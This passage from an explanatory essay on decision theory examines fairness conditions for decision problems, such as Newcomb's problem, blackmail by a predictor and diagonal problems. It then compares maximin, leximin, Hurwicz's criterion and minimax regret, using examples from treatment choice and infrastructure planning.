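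The narrowest candidate is an act condition, which allows the payoff to depend on what the agent does and on outside circumstances, but on nothing else about her. In 2010 Yudkowsky argued that causal decision theory is the best theory for this class. Newcomb's problem falls outside it, because the predictor fills the box according to what the agent is going to do. Yudkowsky applied the condition to the mechanism that produces the payoffs rather than to a record of past payoffs, which can be misleading. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people of one genotype ill for a month and everyone else ill for a day. If only people with the unlucky genotype have ever tried B, illness will appear from the record to depend only on the choice of vaccine.

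An output condition also lets the payoff depend on the act that the agent's procedure will output in a decision she actually faces, which admits Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky described an agent who works out what happens to each type of chooser and then makes the choice of the type that does best. He claimed that no agent could systematically outperform her on this class, and designed his timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, to recommend the same choices. He pointed out that Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem fails the condition, because the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the person to decide by tossing a coin. The payoff then depends on how the person decides as well as on what she takes.

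Both of Yudkowsky's claims rest on the same argument. If everyone who makes a given choice gets the same payoff, each choice has a single payoff. An agent who knows these payoffs and picks the choice with the highest one must do at least as well as anyone else. The argument assumes that the agent can know the payoffs.

Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Fair problem class* (2017) uses a wider policy condition, under which payoffs may depend on an agent's choices and policies but not directly on her algorithm. A policy includes what she would do in situations that never arise. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can run a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer is a perfect predictor, and she runs the program and sends a blackmail letter only if she predicts that the letter would make the victim pay. An agent whose policy is to refuse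 never receives the letter, so her payoff depends on how she would have responded to it.

Functional decision theory recommends refusing to pay, even after the blackmail letter has arrived. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay with probability 0.0009, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. Refusing remains the cheaper policy until the error rate reaches 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory gives an agent the best predisposition for any fair problem, and they prefer a formulation in which the agent chooses a whole policy. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds the advice insane even when the blackmailer wants only $1 to prevent ruin, because someone who holds the letter can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

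If the class of problems is unrestricted, payoffs may depend on the agent's code. *Fair problem class* gives the example of paying $10 to an agent who chooses X because it comes first in the alphabet, and nothing to an agent who chooses X because she wants the money. Nobody claims that any theory is best across the unrestricted class, since a problem can reward or punish any algorithm directly.

| What the payoff may depend on | Newcomb's problem | Blackmail by a predictor | Problem built from XDT | Theory claimed to be best |
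|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Excluded | Excluded | Admitted | Causal decision theory |
| The act the agent will output | Admitted | Excluded | Admitted | Timeless decision theory |
| The agent's whole policy | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Functional decision theory |
| The agent's code | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | None |

### Why none of the conditions excludes Skalse's problem

Skalse's problem meets even the act condition, because the contents of the boxes depend on what XDT permits and not on who chooses. If XDT is causal decision theory, the problem is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can outperform a causal decision theorist on problems that meet this condition. The short argument for that claim fails because it relies on the agent knowing the payoff of each act, and here those payoffs depend on what her own theory recommends. If we suppose that she knows them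 and takes the better box, we reach the contradiction described earlier.

A formal version of fairness gives the same result. In provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, a problem can be defined as fair if any two agents who output the same action get the same outcome. For any decision theory expressible in this setting, there is then a fair problem that gives the best outcome only to agents who act differently from the theory. One such theory would perform optimally on any given provably fair problem if it were supplemented with some finite set of true axioms chosen for that problem. But adding axioms, like patching XDT, produces a new theory, which misses the best outcome on some other fair problem.

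Yudkowsky and Soares recognize the difficulty in a footnote. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts like Fiona, their functional decision theorist. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows causal decision theory, might win. They consider this unfair to Fiona and suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a game that punishes acting like Carl. They say they don't know how to make such substitutions in a principled and general way.

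In Skalse's problem the substitution is easy. Each theory faces the version of the problem built around it, and those that recommend the transparent box do better. This is a reasonable way to rank the theories, since none loses merely because the organizer singled it out. But suppose a game pays $100 for acting like Fiona and unlike Carl. The game's description doesn't specify whether, when Carl plays, it should pay him for acting like himself and unlike Fiona, or leave Fiona's role alone and replace only his.

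The choice of substitution can reverse the verdict, as in a case from Schwarz. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he prefers a miserable life to none. Functional decision theory therefore recommends that he have children. A causal decision theorist with the same father declines and has a much better life. The son's payoff depends only on what he does now, because his father's decision is in the past.

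If the causal decision theorist's father must instead have followed causal decision theory, he would probably have declined to have children too, and the son would probably not exist. The functional decision theorist does better on that comparison. A reader of Schwarz's post objected that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned alike, since the first would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied that the father's choice is only evidence about the son's, so nothing in the case is impossible. His reply answers the objection but doesn't settle which comparison to use.

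Banning every problem that refers to the output of a theory other than the chooser's own would exclude the original version of Skalse's problem and keep the prisoner's dilemma between twins. But it would also exclude ordinary games in which one player follows XDT and the other doesn't, because the first player's move is an output of XDT.

### The symmetrical ultimatum game

A theory can lose in a game against another agent even when nobody designed the game around that theory. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from 2015, two agents each name a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total at most 10, each agent gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The first agent predicts the second perfectly, and the second knows this, so she can name 9 and expect the first to name 1. The post calls it uncomfortable that better prediction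 can leave an agent worse off.

The symmetrical ultimatum game has nearly the same rules, except that each number must be at least 1. Take any procedure X and let it play against a copy of itself. Both have the same expected payoff by symmetry, and together they get at most $10, so each averages at most $5. Now replace one player with a rock marked "$9", which counts as naming 9. There are two possibilities:

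- X always names 1 against the rock, since any higher number would leave both with nothing. In the problem "play against X", the rock gets $9, while X gets at most $5.
- X sometimes names a higher number against the rock. In the problem "play against the rock", X then averages less than $1, while a rock marked "$1" gets $1 every time.

Either way, some rival does better than X on one of the two problems. So for any X, a class that includes games against X and against simple rocks contains a problem on which some rival does better than X. This doesn't make the rock marked "$9" a good procedure. It gets nothing against another rock like itself, so it doesn't dominate a procedure that yields.

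Defenders of logical decision theory, a family that includes functional decision theory, have argued that the game is unfair. Their agent might yield to a natural rock but refuse to yield to an agent that had turned itself into one to get the $9. The game would then reward being a rock, and not just naming 9, which violates the policy condition. This objection holds if the opponent treats rocks and imitators differently, but not if she yields to anybody she expects to name 9. In that case, anyone except her own copy can get $9 by naming 9 while she names 1. The copy can't, because its number always matches hers.

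Calling the game unfair because it is played against an agent also leaves that agent's own theory with no guarantee for games against the theory's followers. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares present functional decision theory as working equally well with one agent or many. Someone who adopts it for that reason could hardly treat meeting another follower as a rare exception.

A better objection is that nobody can choose to be the natural rock. If X yields only to objects that nobody made to exploit it, an engineer who builds a machine that always names 9 won't collect $9 from X, so the rock's success gives her no reason to reject X. Another critic argues that the rock isn't the real opponent, because it has no preferences and can't win anything. If somebody placed it there on purpose, the game is against that person. Both objections weaken the rock as a rival to X, but neither changes what X gets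 when it faces a rock that happens to be there.

X could also yield only some of the time. If it names 1 against the rock with probability just below 5/9, the rock averages just under $5, so nobody gains by imitating it. X then averages just under $0.56 against the rock, while always naming 1 would earn $1. Giving up the difference may be a sensible way to discourage greedy opponents, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how often X meets opponents who respond to the threat and how often it meets rocks.

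### Whether fairness has independent grounds

Schwarz argues that functional decision theory does better than its rivals only under a peculiar reading of fairness tailored to it. The disagreement is about what it means for an outcome to "depend" on the agent's behaviour. In one standard example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an evidential decision theorist gives up a harmless pleasure here, because abstaining is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. She can answer that the outcome does depend on smoking, in the evidential sense that matters to her. A causal decision theorist can reject Newcomb's problem as unfair, because the contents of the opaque box affect the payoff and are now outside the agent's control.

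The output condition has some support that doesn't presuppose functional decision theory. Yudkowsky's 2010 argument used Derek Parfit's case of a stranded hitchhiker who promises to reward a driver after reaching home. The driver doesn't care which decision theory the hitchhiker follows. She will spend $20 on a rescue only if she expects to receive the promised $100, and people can often tell whether someone means to keep a promise. Such predictions are common, so a class that excludes them omits problems people actually face.

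Causal decision theory also gives a reason to treat predictors differently from lesions. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the predictor makes its prediction, but would refuse to bind herself to abstain from smoking, because that wouldn't affect the lesion. This supports designing agents for problems that meet the output condition, at least when the predictions are still to come. It doesn't show that someone who already faces the boxes should leave $1,000 behind.

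Neither argument supports a sharp boundary. Yudkowsky admits that the real-life hitchhiker's case is not strictly fair, since a person's blushes may depend on her beliefs or reasoning as well as on what she will do. The boundary is also unclear in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. She can work out the prediction and then take both boxes, but a predictor who foresees this will leave the opaque box empty. In *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, a LessWrong thread, one contributor finds the problem unfair in spirit and can't fit it into any of his proposed classes. Another points to a formal definition that includes it, and says the problem looks fair to him when he imagines a long series of such problems in which the predictor learns from the agent's earlier choices.

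Schwarz would prefer to judge theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks selfish causal decision theorists generally do better by that test, but accepts that he can't prove it is the right test. His preference is no more neutral than the fairness conditions, because ignoring how a problem came about also means ignoring how an agent's policy affects whether she gets blackmailed.

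The best independent reason for including problems with predictors in the class is that people and programs will meet predictors. The same reason applies to problems with copies, stubborn opponents and imperfect readers of character. It doesn't show that any theory dominates in that class. Anyone who relies on it must have some idea of which problems an agent is likely to face, even if she can't put a probability on each one.

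## Maximin: ranking procedures by their worst result

When each of two procedures beats the other on some problem, dominance can't rank them, but maximin usually can, by comparing their security levels (their lowest payoffs). In the earlier table, P's lowest payoff is 5 and Q's is 4, so maximin picks P, even though Q earns 7 more on problem 1. Maximin would still pick P if Q's payoff on problem 1 rose from 12 to 12 million.

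*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) restates Wald's reason for using the rule without a prior distribution, which is that a person can reasonably look for results that are satisfactory whatever the true state is. A security level is a guarantee of this kind. An average is never lower than the smallest number in it, so P's expected performance is at least 5 under every problem distribution, while Q's can fall to 4. Splitting problem 2 into nine versions, which reversed the ranking under equal weights, doesn't affect the guarantee, because repeating a number doesn't change the minimum.

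Maximin ignores every payoff above a procedure's minimum. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider a firm that may face a recession or a boom. Suppose one plan earns 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and another earns 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second plan. If every plan would earn less in a recession than any plan would earn in a boom, the boom payoffs never affect the ranking. Puppe and Schlag show that John Milnor's axioms for maximin don't justify ignoring the boom payoffs, because in such a case the axioms are equally compatible with ignoring the recession and comparing only the boom payoffs.

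### A problem on which everyone gets nothing

Now add a hopeless problem, on which every procedure earns 0:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure P | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Procedure Q | 12 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Procedure R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

All three procedures now tie, so maximin permits even R, which earns less than P on every other problem. Problem 4 removes the whole ranking even though it gives no reason to prefer one procedure to another.

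Maximin can rate every rule as optimal in ordinary statistics too. Suppose a doctor knows nothing about two treatments, each of which either succeeds or fails. One possibility is that neither ever succeeds, so every rule for choosing between them has the same security level, 0. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) calls this verdict uninformative. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, call it typical when both options can be arbitrarily bad.

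Hostile predictors can have the same effect even if no single problem is hopeless. Suppose that for each procedure X, the class contains a predictor who pays nothing to agents that run X and $100 to everyone else. Every procedure then gets nothing on one of these problems, so all security levels are 0. If the predictors can also impose fines of any size, no procedure has a lowest payoff. Maximin does no better on the class of computable environments that Lattimore and Hutter studied, since it includes an environment that gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does.

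This difficulty also arises in practice when training learning agents. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) study a method in which an adversary chooses levels, such as mazes, for an agent to practise on. They note that an adversary trying to minimize the agent's performance tends to choose impossible levels. The agent learns nothing from these because it fails whatever it does.

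### Breaking the ties

Lexicographic maximin, or leximin, breaks ties between worst results by comparing the second-worst results, then the third-worst, and so on. With the hopeless problem included, P's payoffs from lowest to highest are 0, 5, 5, 5, Q's are 0, 4, 6, 12 and R's are 0, 4, 4, 4. Leximin therefore ranks P first, Q second and R last.

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, gives axioms for the rule. One requires that adding states on which all options are equivalent not change the choice, and maximin violates it in the table above. The others include requirements that the choice respect dominance, not depend on how the states are labelled, and depend only on the order of the outcomes. Together the axioms leave only leximin and its optimistic counterpart, which compares the best results first. Adding a weak requirement of pessimism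 eliminates the counterpart.

Leximin, however, lacks one of maximin's advantages, which is that splitting a problem into identical versions never changes the ranking. Suppose A earns 1 on one problem and 5 on another, while B earns 4 and 1. Both have a worst result of 1, and A's other result is better, so leximin picks A. If we split the first problem into two identical versions, A's results become 1, 1, 5 and B's become 1, 4, 4, so leximin picks B. Maskin thinks that indifference to how finely one divides the states (here, the problems) captures complete ignorance better than any other property.

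When each procedure faces a hostile predictor that pays it nothing, leximin can still rank the procedures, but the ranking may depend on an arbitrary count of similar problems. If the class contains two versions of the predictor that pays P nothing, and only one such predictor for each rival, leximin ranks P last however much P earns elsewhere, assuming the rivals earn something on the remaining problems.

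### Why maximin can ignore evidence

In *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, Manski (2019) describes a hypothetical cancer that is usually fatal. Patients live one year on average with the existing treatment. With a new treatment, they will live either four months or five years on average, and nobody knows which. Researchers run a randomized trial, and doctors adopt the new treatment if a conventional statistical test favours it. The test has a 5 percent chance of leading them to adopt the new treatment if it is worse, and a 20 percent chance of leading them to reject it if it is better.

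Manski uses these figures to compare tests, but they also show how maximin treats the trial. The entries are average life spans in years:

| | New treatment is worse | New treatment is better | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the test | 0.97 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Always adopt it | 0.33 | 5 | 0.33 |

Maximin recommends never adopting the new treatment, whatever the trial shows. Compared with following the test, this spares patients an average loss of about 12 days if the treatment is worse, but deprives them of 3.2 years if it is better. A larger trial wouldn't change the recommendation. Even if the chance of wrongly adopting the treatment were one in a million, following the test would have a security level slightly below the one year guaranteed by never adopting it. An infallible trial would only make the two procedures tie, because patients would still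 live for one year if the new treatment were worse.

Savage had this kind of case in mind when he called Wald's rule ultra-pessimistic. He objected that it could leave a person "behaving as though he were in complete ignorance" no matter how much relevant evidence they collected (quoted in Manski 2019, *Econometrics for Decision Making*). He also complained that nobody had ever suggested a serious justification for the rule (quoted in a longer extract from cemmap, a British research centre for econometrics).

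The charge that maximin ignores data is fair in the cancer example, but not always. If two treatments do badly in different circumstances, a rule that uses data can have a better worst case than always choosing one of them. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) argues that maximin typically ignores data, because a rule that sometimes departs from the treatment with the better worst case has a lower guarantee. That argument fails in such cases. Suppose treatment A gives 3 years in case 1 and 1.1 years in case 2, while treatment B gives 1 year in case 1 and 3 years in case 2. Following a trial that identifies the better treatment 90 percent of the time yields an average of 2.8 years in case 1 and 2.81 in case 2. Always choosing A guarantees only 1.1 years, so following the trial is better under maximin.

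Suppose we add case 3, in which A gives 1.1 years and B gives 1. Following the trial yields 1.09 years there, less than always choosing A. Maximin now selects always choosing A, although doing so gains only about four days in case 3 and loses 1.71 years in case 2.

Montiel Olea and colleagues state that never leaving the status quo is maximin optimal, whatever the data, if the status quo's worst result occurs in a case where the alternative is no better. No rule can do better than the status quo in that case, so none can have a higher security level. In one of their applications, a policy maker has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries and must decide whether to adopt it in her own. If she cannot rule out that the policy would do harm at home, she can disregard every estimate under maximin.

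*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* also considers a milder version of maximin, which scores a rule in each state by a quantile of its results over repeated samples instead of by their average. If we use the median, following the cancer test scores 1 year when the new treatment is worse and 5 years when it is better, because the test is right more than half the time in both cases. Its security level rises to 1 year, the same as that of never adopting the treatment, so the milder version ranks the two rules equally and doctors may choose either.

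### Safe options and real opponents

Security levels are more informative when every problem offers a safe option, as in Skalse's two-box problems, where the transparent box always holds $1,000. A procedure that always takes the transparent box gets $1,000 on every problem. If the class contains the problem built from each procedure on the menu, no procedure can guarantee more, because $1,000 is the most it can get on the problem built from it. Maximin therefore provides a usable ranking even on a class where every procedure loses to some rival, because a security level depends only on a procedure's own payoffs and not on the comparison with a rival's that the diagonal construction makes.

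However, the advice is incomplete. A procedure that takes the transparent box on its own problem, and the opaque box wherever that box is full, also guarantees $1,000 and often earns $2,000, but maximin ranks it no higher than one that always takes the transparent box. The existing cancer treatment is also a safe option, and maximin disregards the trial because the existing treatment guarantees a year of life.

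The case for maximin is stronger if an opponent chooses the problem. Suppose she knows which procedure the agent runs, can choose any problem in the class, and wants the agent to earn as little as possible. If the agent runs P, it will earn 5. If it runs Q, she will choose problem 2 and it will earn 4. Choosing P isn't pessimistic in this case, because the agent will earn the security level of whichever procedure it runs.

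All three assumptions about the opponent matter. If the opponent can't produce problem 2, Q gets at least 6 and is the better choice. Most opponents also have their own aims. A thief wants money and gains nothing from burning down the house, so a householder who prepares only for the most destructive thing a thief could do may neglect the locks. In a drug trial, nobody chooses the disease in response to the doctor's rule.

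### Mixing the best case with the worst

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule for situations in which the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. It scores each procedure by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs:

H(d) = α × (best payoff of d) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff of d)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the rule reduces to maximin when α is 0. On the original three problems, P scores 5 and Q scores 4 + 8α, so Q wins if α is above 1/8. Adding the hopeless problem changes the scores to 5α and 12α, so Q wins for any α above 0. Someone with α = 0.1 would therefore switch from P to Q when the hopeless problem is added, even though both procedures get 0 on it.

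Pettigrew, in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, presents a simplified version of the axioms behind rules of this kind. Applied to procedures and problems, they are:

- Preferences are transitive, and every procedure is at least as good as itself.
- A procedure that does at least as well on every problem is at least as good, and one that does better on every problem is better.
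- Relabelling the problems, so that the same payoffs occur in a different order, makes no difference.
- If two procedures each earn the same on one problem as on another, merging those two problems into one doesn't change how the procedures compare.

These axioms imply that two procedures with the same best and worst payoffs are equally good, and that one procedure is better than another if its best and worst payoffs are both higher. They do not determine the value of α, or even require it to be constant.

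One objection to all such rules is that they ignore everything between the extremes. Suppose X scores 0, 0 and 1 on three problems, Y scores 0, 1 and 1, and Z scores 1, 1 and 0. X scores the same on problems 1 and 2, and so does Z, so we can merge those two problems. X then scores 0 and 1 while Z scores 1 and 0, so relabelling the problems makes them equally good. Z is also Y with the original problems relabelled, so these rules must rank X and Y equally, even though Y never scores less than X and scores more on problem 2.

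Y therefore dominates X, but under the axioms we cannot prefer Y. Pettigrew points out that strengthening the second axiom to respect this kind of dominance makes the axioms inconsistent. He likes Hurwicz's general approach but now considers the restriction to best and worst cases too severe. One of his readers suggested that people who refuse to assign probabilities have no principled way to weigh the middle cases.

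### Which problems count

Adding a problem to the class can lower a procedure's security level but never raise it. If every procedure earns at least its current security level on the new problem, the security levels stay the same. Someone using maximin can therefore leave out such easy problems without affecting the choice. She also doesn't need to know how common any problem is.

Adding a hard problem, however, can change the choice. If P earns 1 and Q earns 2 on the new problem, maximin switches from P to Q, and nothing on the original three problems can reverse the decision. Removing problem 2 from the original set also makes Q the winner, with a security level of 6 against P's 5. The earlier correction to the scale of problem 2, which multiplies its payoffs by ten, produces the same security levels and so also favors Q.

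For a fixed set of procedures and a fixed payoff scale, maximin's choice thus depends entirely on the worst problems that someone decided to include. Even if the hopeless problem has a one-in-a-billion chance of arising, maximin gives it the same influence as a problem that arises every day. Excluding it makes maximin choose P again, but the natural reason for excluding it is that it is too improbable to matter. Someone who gives that reason needs at least a rough judgment of probability before she can apply maximin.

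## Minimax regret: ranking procedures by their largest shortfall

Maximin stops ranking procedures once the class contains a problem on which everyone gets nothing, because it compares bare payoffs. Savage's criterion compares each payoff with what another procedure would have earned on the same problem. Take a menu M and a problem class C, and write u(d, x) for the payoff of procedure d on problem x. The regret of d on x is

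r(d, x) = max u(d′, x) − u(d, x), where the maximum runs over every procedure d′ in M

The benchmark on each problem is thus the best procedure on the menu, and minimax regret minimizes the largest r(d, x) over all problems x in C. For P and Q the regrets are:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure P | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Procedure Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

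Minimax regret selects Q rather than P, the maximin choice, because Q falls short of P by at most 1, while P can fall short of Q by 7.

With two procedures and two problems, minimax regret always agrees with equal weights. If each procedure wins once, the one with the bigger win has both the higher total and the smaller regret. With more problems the two methods can disagree. A procedure that beats its rival by 7 on one problem and loses by 6 on each of a hundred others has a largest regret of 6, against the rival's 7, so minimax regret ranks it first. *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, gives the example of Alex, who likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes every other kind. Suppose he would eat an unmarked bar if he knew it was either Swiss or from one other particular country, whichever country that was. Maximin and minimax regret then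 both require him to eat a bar that could come from any of six countries, regardless of how many of them make chocolate he dislikes.

### What cancels out

On the hopeless problem, the benchmark is 0 and every procedure gets 0, so every regret is 0 and Q still ranks ahead. More generally, adding the same amount to every procedure's payoff on a problem doesn't change the regrets. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, see this as an advantage for planners of energy infrastructure. If Britain switches to heating its homes with hydrogen, it will face large costs that don't depend on how much generating capacity an electricity planner builds. Those costs could determine a decision based on the highest total cost, but they cancel out of the regrets.

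Given a distribution of problems, minimizing expected regret selects the same procedure as maximizing expected payoff. Expected regret is the benchmark's expected payoff minus the procedure's, and the benchmark's expected payoff is the same for every procedure. The benchmark therefore affects the choice only when procedures are ranked by their worst-case regret instead of their average regret.

In Manski's cancer example, where maximin disregarded the trial, the regrets in years of life are:

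| | New treatment is worse | New treatment is better | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt it | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Follow the conventional test | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Follow a more lenient test | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always adopt it | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The lenient test uses the same trial but requires weaker evidence to adopt the treatment. If the results are normally distributed, this can swap the error rates, so that doctors wrongly adopt the treatment 20 percent of the time and wrongly reject it 5 percent of the time. The lenient test has the smallest maximum regret of the four rules. The conventional test does worse than adopting the treatment without any trial, because wrongly rejecting it loses four years and wrongly adopting it loses eight months. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski criticizes the use of the usual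 error rates because they don't account for the size of such losses, and he recommends maximum regret as the measure of how informative a trial is.

These figures score each rule before anyone sees the data. Lim and Park (2026) show in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that someone who chooses a rule this way may want to abandon it once the data arrive, as when a regulator publishes a standard for new drugs and then rejects a drug that meets it. A Bayesian can then use her updated distribution, but minimax regret has no obvious counterpart. One could update every possible distribution over the states, but if the data could have arisen in any state, the result is again every possible distribution. Minimax regret is a reason to choose a complete rule before seeing the data, but someone who already has the data may need another reason to follow it.

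### A procedure that nobody chooses

Adding the dominated procedure R, which earns 4 on every problem, leaves the regrets of P and Q unchanged because R never sets the benchmark. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, point out that this is true of any dominated addition. A procedure that is best on a single problem can matter a great deal, however badly it does elsewhere. Drop the old R and let the name stand from now on for a specialist that earns 0, 14 and 0. The regrets become:

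| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure P | 7 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Procedure Q | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Procedure R | 12 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Adding R moves the choice from Q to P, although R ranks last and the payoffs of P and Q haven't changed. R raises the benchmark on problem 2 from 5 to 14, which adds 9 to the regret of both P and Q there. Both now have their largest regret on problem 2, so P is chosen because it earns 1 more than Q there, and Q's lead of 7 on problem 1 no longer affects the choice. The criterion selects Q if R earns less than 11 on problem 2, P if R earns between 11 and 17, and R if it earns more than 17.

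P wins when all three procedures are available, but it loses to either of the others in a pairwise comparison. Q beats both P and R, and R beats P because, when only those two are available, R's largest regret is 5 and P's is 9. Anderson and Zachary give another example in which the pairwise comparisons form a cycle. For this reason, *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) represents regret minimizers by choice functions, which list the acceptable options in each available set, instead of by a single order of preference.

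Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, someone can always make it the minimax-regret choice by designing an additional option. Like R, the new option can be very good in the scenario where the favoured option is best and poor in all the others. This is a practical worry when firms propose the options. Britain's National Grid, for instance, has used minimax regret in its yearly review of which network projects to start. In an example with three projects, X, Y and Z, the criterion selects only Y when all three are available, with a largest regret of 2. If nobody proposes Z, it selects both X and Y, with a largest regret of 1. A competitor could therefore keep X from going ahead by proposing Z, even though Z never goes ahead either.

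Anderson and Zachary find that a benchmark based on the median option is harder to manipulate, because one extreme payoff has less influence on it. But it doesn't help here. With only P and Q, the median benchmark lies halfway between them and the criterion picks Q. Adding R makes P the median on every problem, so P's largest shortfall is 0, Q's is 1, and the choice again moves to P.

### Diagonal problems on the menu

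Problem 2 could itself be a diagonal problem. Suppose it offers three options, and an organizer works out which of them P and Q will take and puts 14 on the remaining one. R is then the rule "take the third option here" and is useless on other problems. Anyone who knows how a diagonal problem works can write such a rule. Missing the prize adds to regret only if the menu includes this rule, because only then is the prize part of the benchmark. In that case, the organizer can make the prize large enough to outweigh every other difference between P and Q.

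Skalse's two-box example shows that little of the ranking may remain. Suppose that every procedure on the menu is deterministic and that the class contains the problem built from each one. Suppose also that the menu includes T, which always takes the transparent box, and O, which always takes the opaque one. On each problem, either T or O takes the better box, so the benchmark is always the content of that box.

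Each procedure has a regret of $1,000 on the problem built from it, whichever box it takes, and no procedure can have a larger regret on any other problem. All the procedures on the menu therefore tie under minimax regret, including O, which maximin would reject because its security level is $0.

Changing the prize breaks the tie. If a full opaque box holds $3,000, taking the transparent box on one's own problem has a regret of $2,000, while taking the empty opaque box has a regret of $1,000. Minimax regret then favours procedures like O, which get nothing on the problems built from them, over procedures like T, which get $1,000. If the prize is $1,500, it favours procedures like T. The ranking depends on whether the prize is more than twice the sure amount, even though no deterministic procedure can ever collect the prize on its own problem.

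### One more problem

Changing the class of problems can reverse the choice even if the menu of procedures stays the same. Suppose the menu contains only P and Q, and we add a problem on which P scores 8 and Q scores 0. Q's largest regret rises to 8 while P's remains 7, so P becomes the minimax-regret choice. If the new problem makes up 5 percent of future problems and the original three share the rest equally, Q's expected performance is about 6.97 and P's is 5.15. P overtakes Q on average only if the new problem's share exceeds 7/31, or about 23 percent.

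A problem, however hard, can reverse the original choice only if P beats Q on it by more than 7. Someone who prefers Q can therefore look for such problems and ignore the rest. This is easier than listing every problem that might arise, but she must still decide whether such a problem is realistic enough to include.

When the decision is a quantity instead of a choice from a list, a few scenarios can determine it. Anderson and Zachary consider a planner who sets n continuous quantities, such as the capacities of n transmission links. If the costs or regrets have a suitably convex shape and the solution is unique, at most n + 1 scenarios determine it. For a single quantity, two scenarios are enough, however many the planner considers. Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

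The minimax regret choice can also depend on whether a planner considers decisions separately or together. In another of their examples, a project costs 3 more than doing nothing in scenario A and 4 less in scenario B. Considered alone, the project should go ahead, because its largest regret is 3, compared with 4 for doing nothing. Now suppose there are two such projects, both facing the same scenario, and neither affects the other's cost. Doing neither has a largest regret of 8, doing both has 6 and doing one has 4. A planner using the criterion would therefore approve both projects if considering them separately, but only one if considering them together.

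### What the axioms keep and give up

In a 1954 paper, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected to the effect of procedures like R. What is now known as Chernoff's condition requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller part of that menu that contains it. Minimax regret violates this condition because it chooses P when the menu is P, Q and R, but Q when the menu is only P and Q.

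Chernoff had also listed the properties that an objective scientist should demand of a criterion, and found that no criterion had all of them when the number of states was finite. When he dropped one of the properties, the only criterion left was to treat all states as equally likely. He concluded that there was no objective way to do science, and delayed publication for several years, hoping that someone would resolve the problem. An earlier discussion paper by Chernoff did circulate, and Hurwicz cited it as the source of his own axioms, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*.

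Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, made a similar study, and the version he published in 1954 contains a table that sets four criteria against a list of axioms. Three of the axioms show what each criterion sacrifices:

| | Duplicating a problem changes nothing | Paying everyone a bonus on one problem changes nothing | Adding a procedure leaves the ranking of the others unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
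| Equal weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hurwicz's rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | Yes | No |

TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls the second axiom "bonus invariance". If every procedure receives an extra 10 on problem 2, the security levels of P and Q become 5 and 6, so maximin switches from P to Q. The bonus doesn't change any regret.

A short example shows why no reasonable criterion can satisfy all three axioms. Suppose procedure A earns 7 and 3 on two problems, while procedure B earns 4 and 6. Bonus invariance lets us subtract 4 from both payoffs on the first problem and 3 from both on the second, which leaves A with 3 and 0, and B with 0 and 3. If the labels of the problems don't matter, A and B are equally good. The same argument applies to any two procedures with equal totals, as long as other procedures on the menu can't affect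 the comparison, so the criterion has to rank procedures by their totals. If we now duplicate the first problem, the totals become 17 for A and 14 for B, so A ranks above B, which violates the axiom that duplicating a problem changes nothing.

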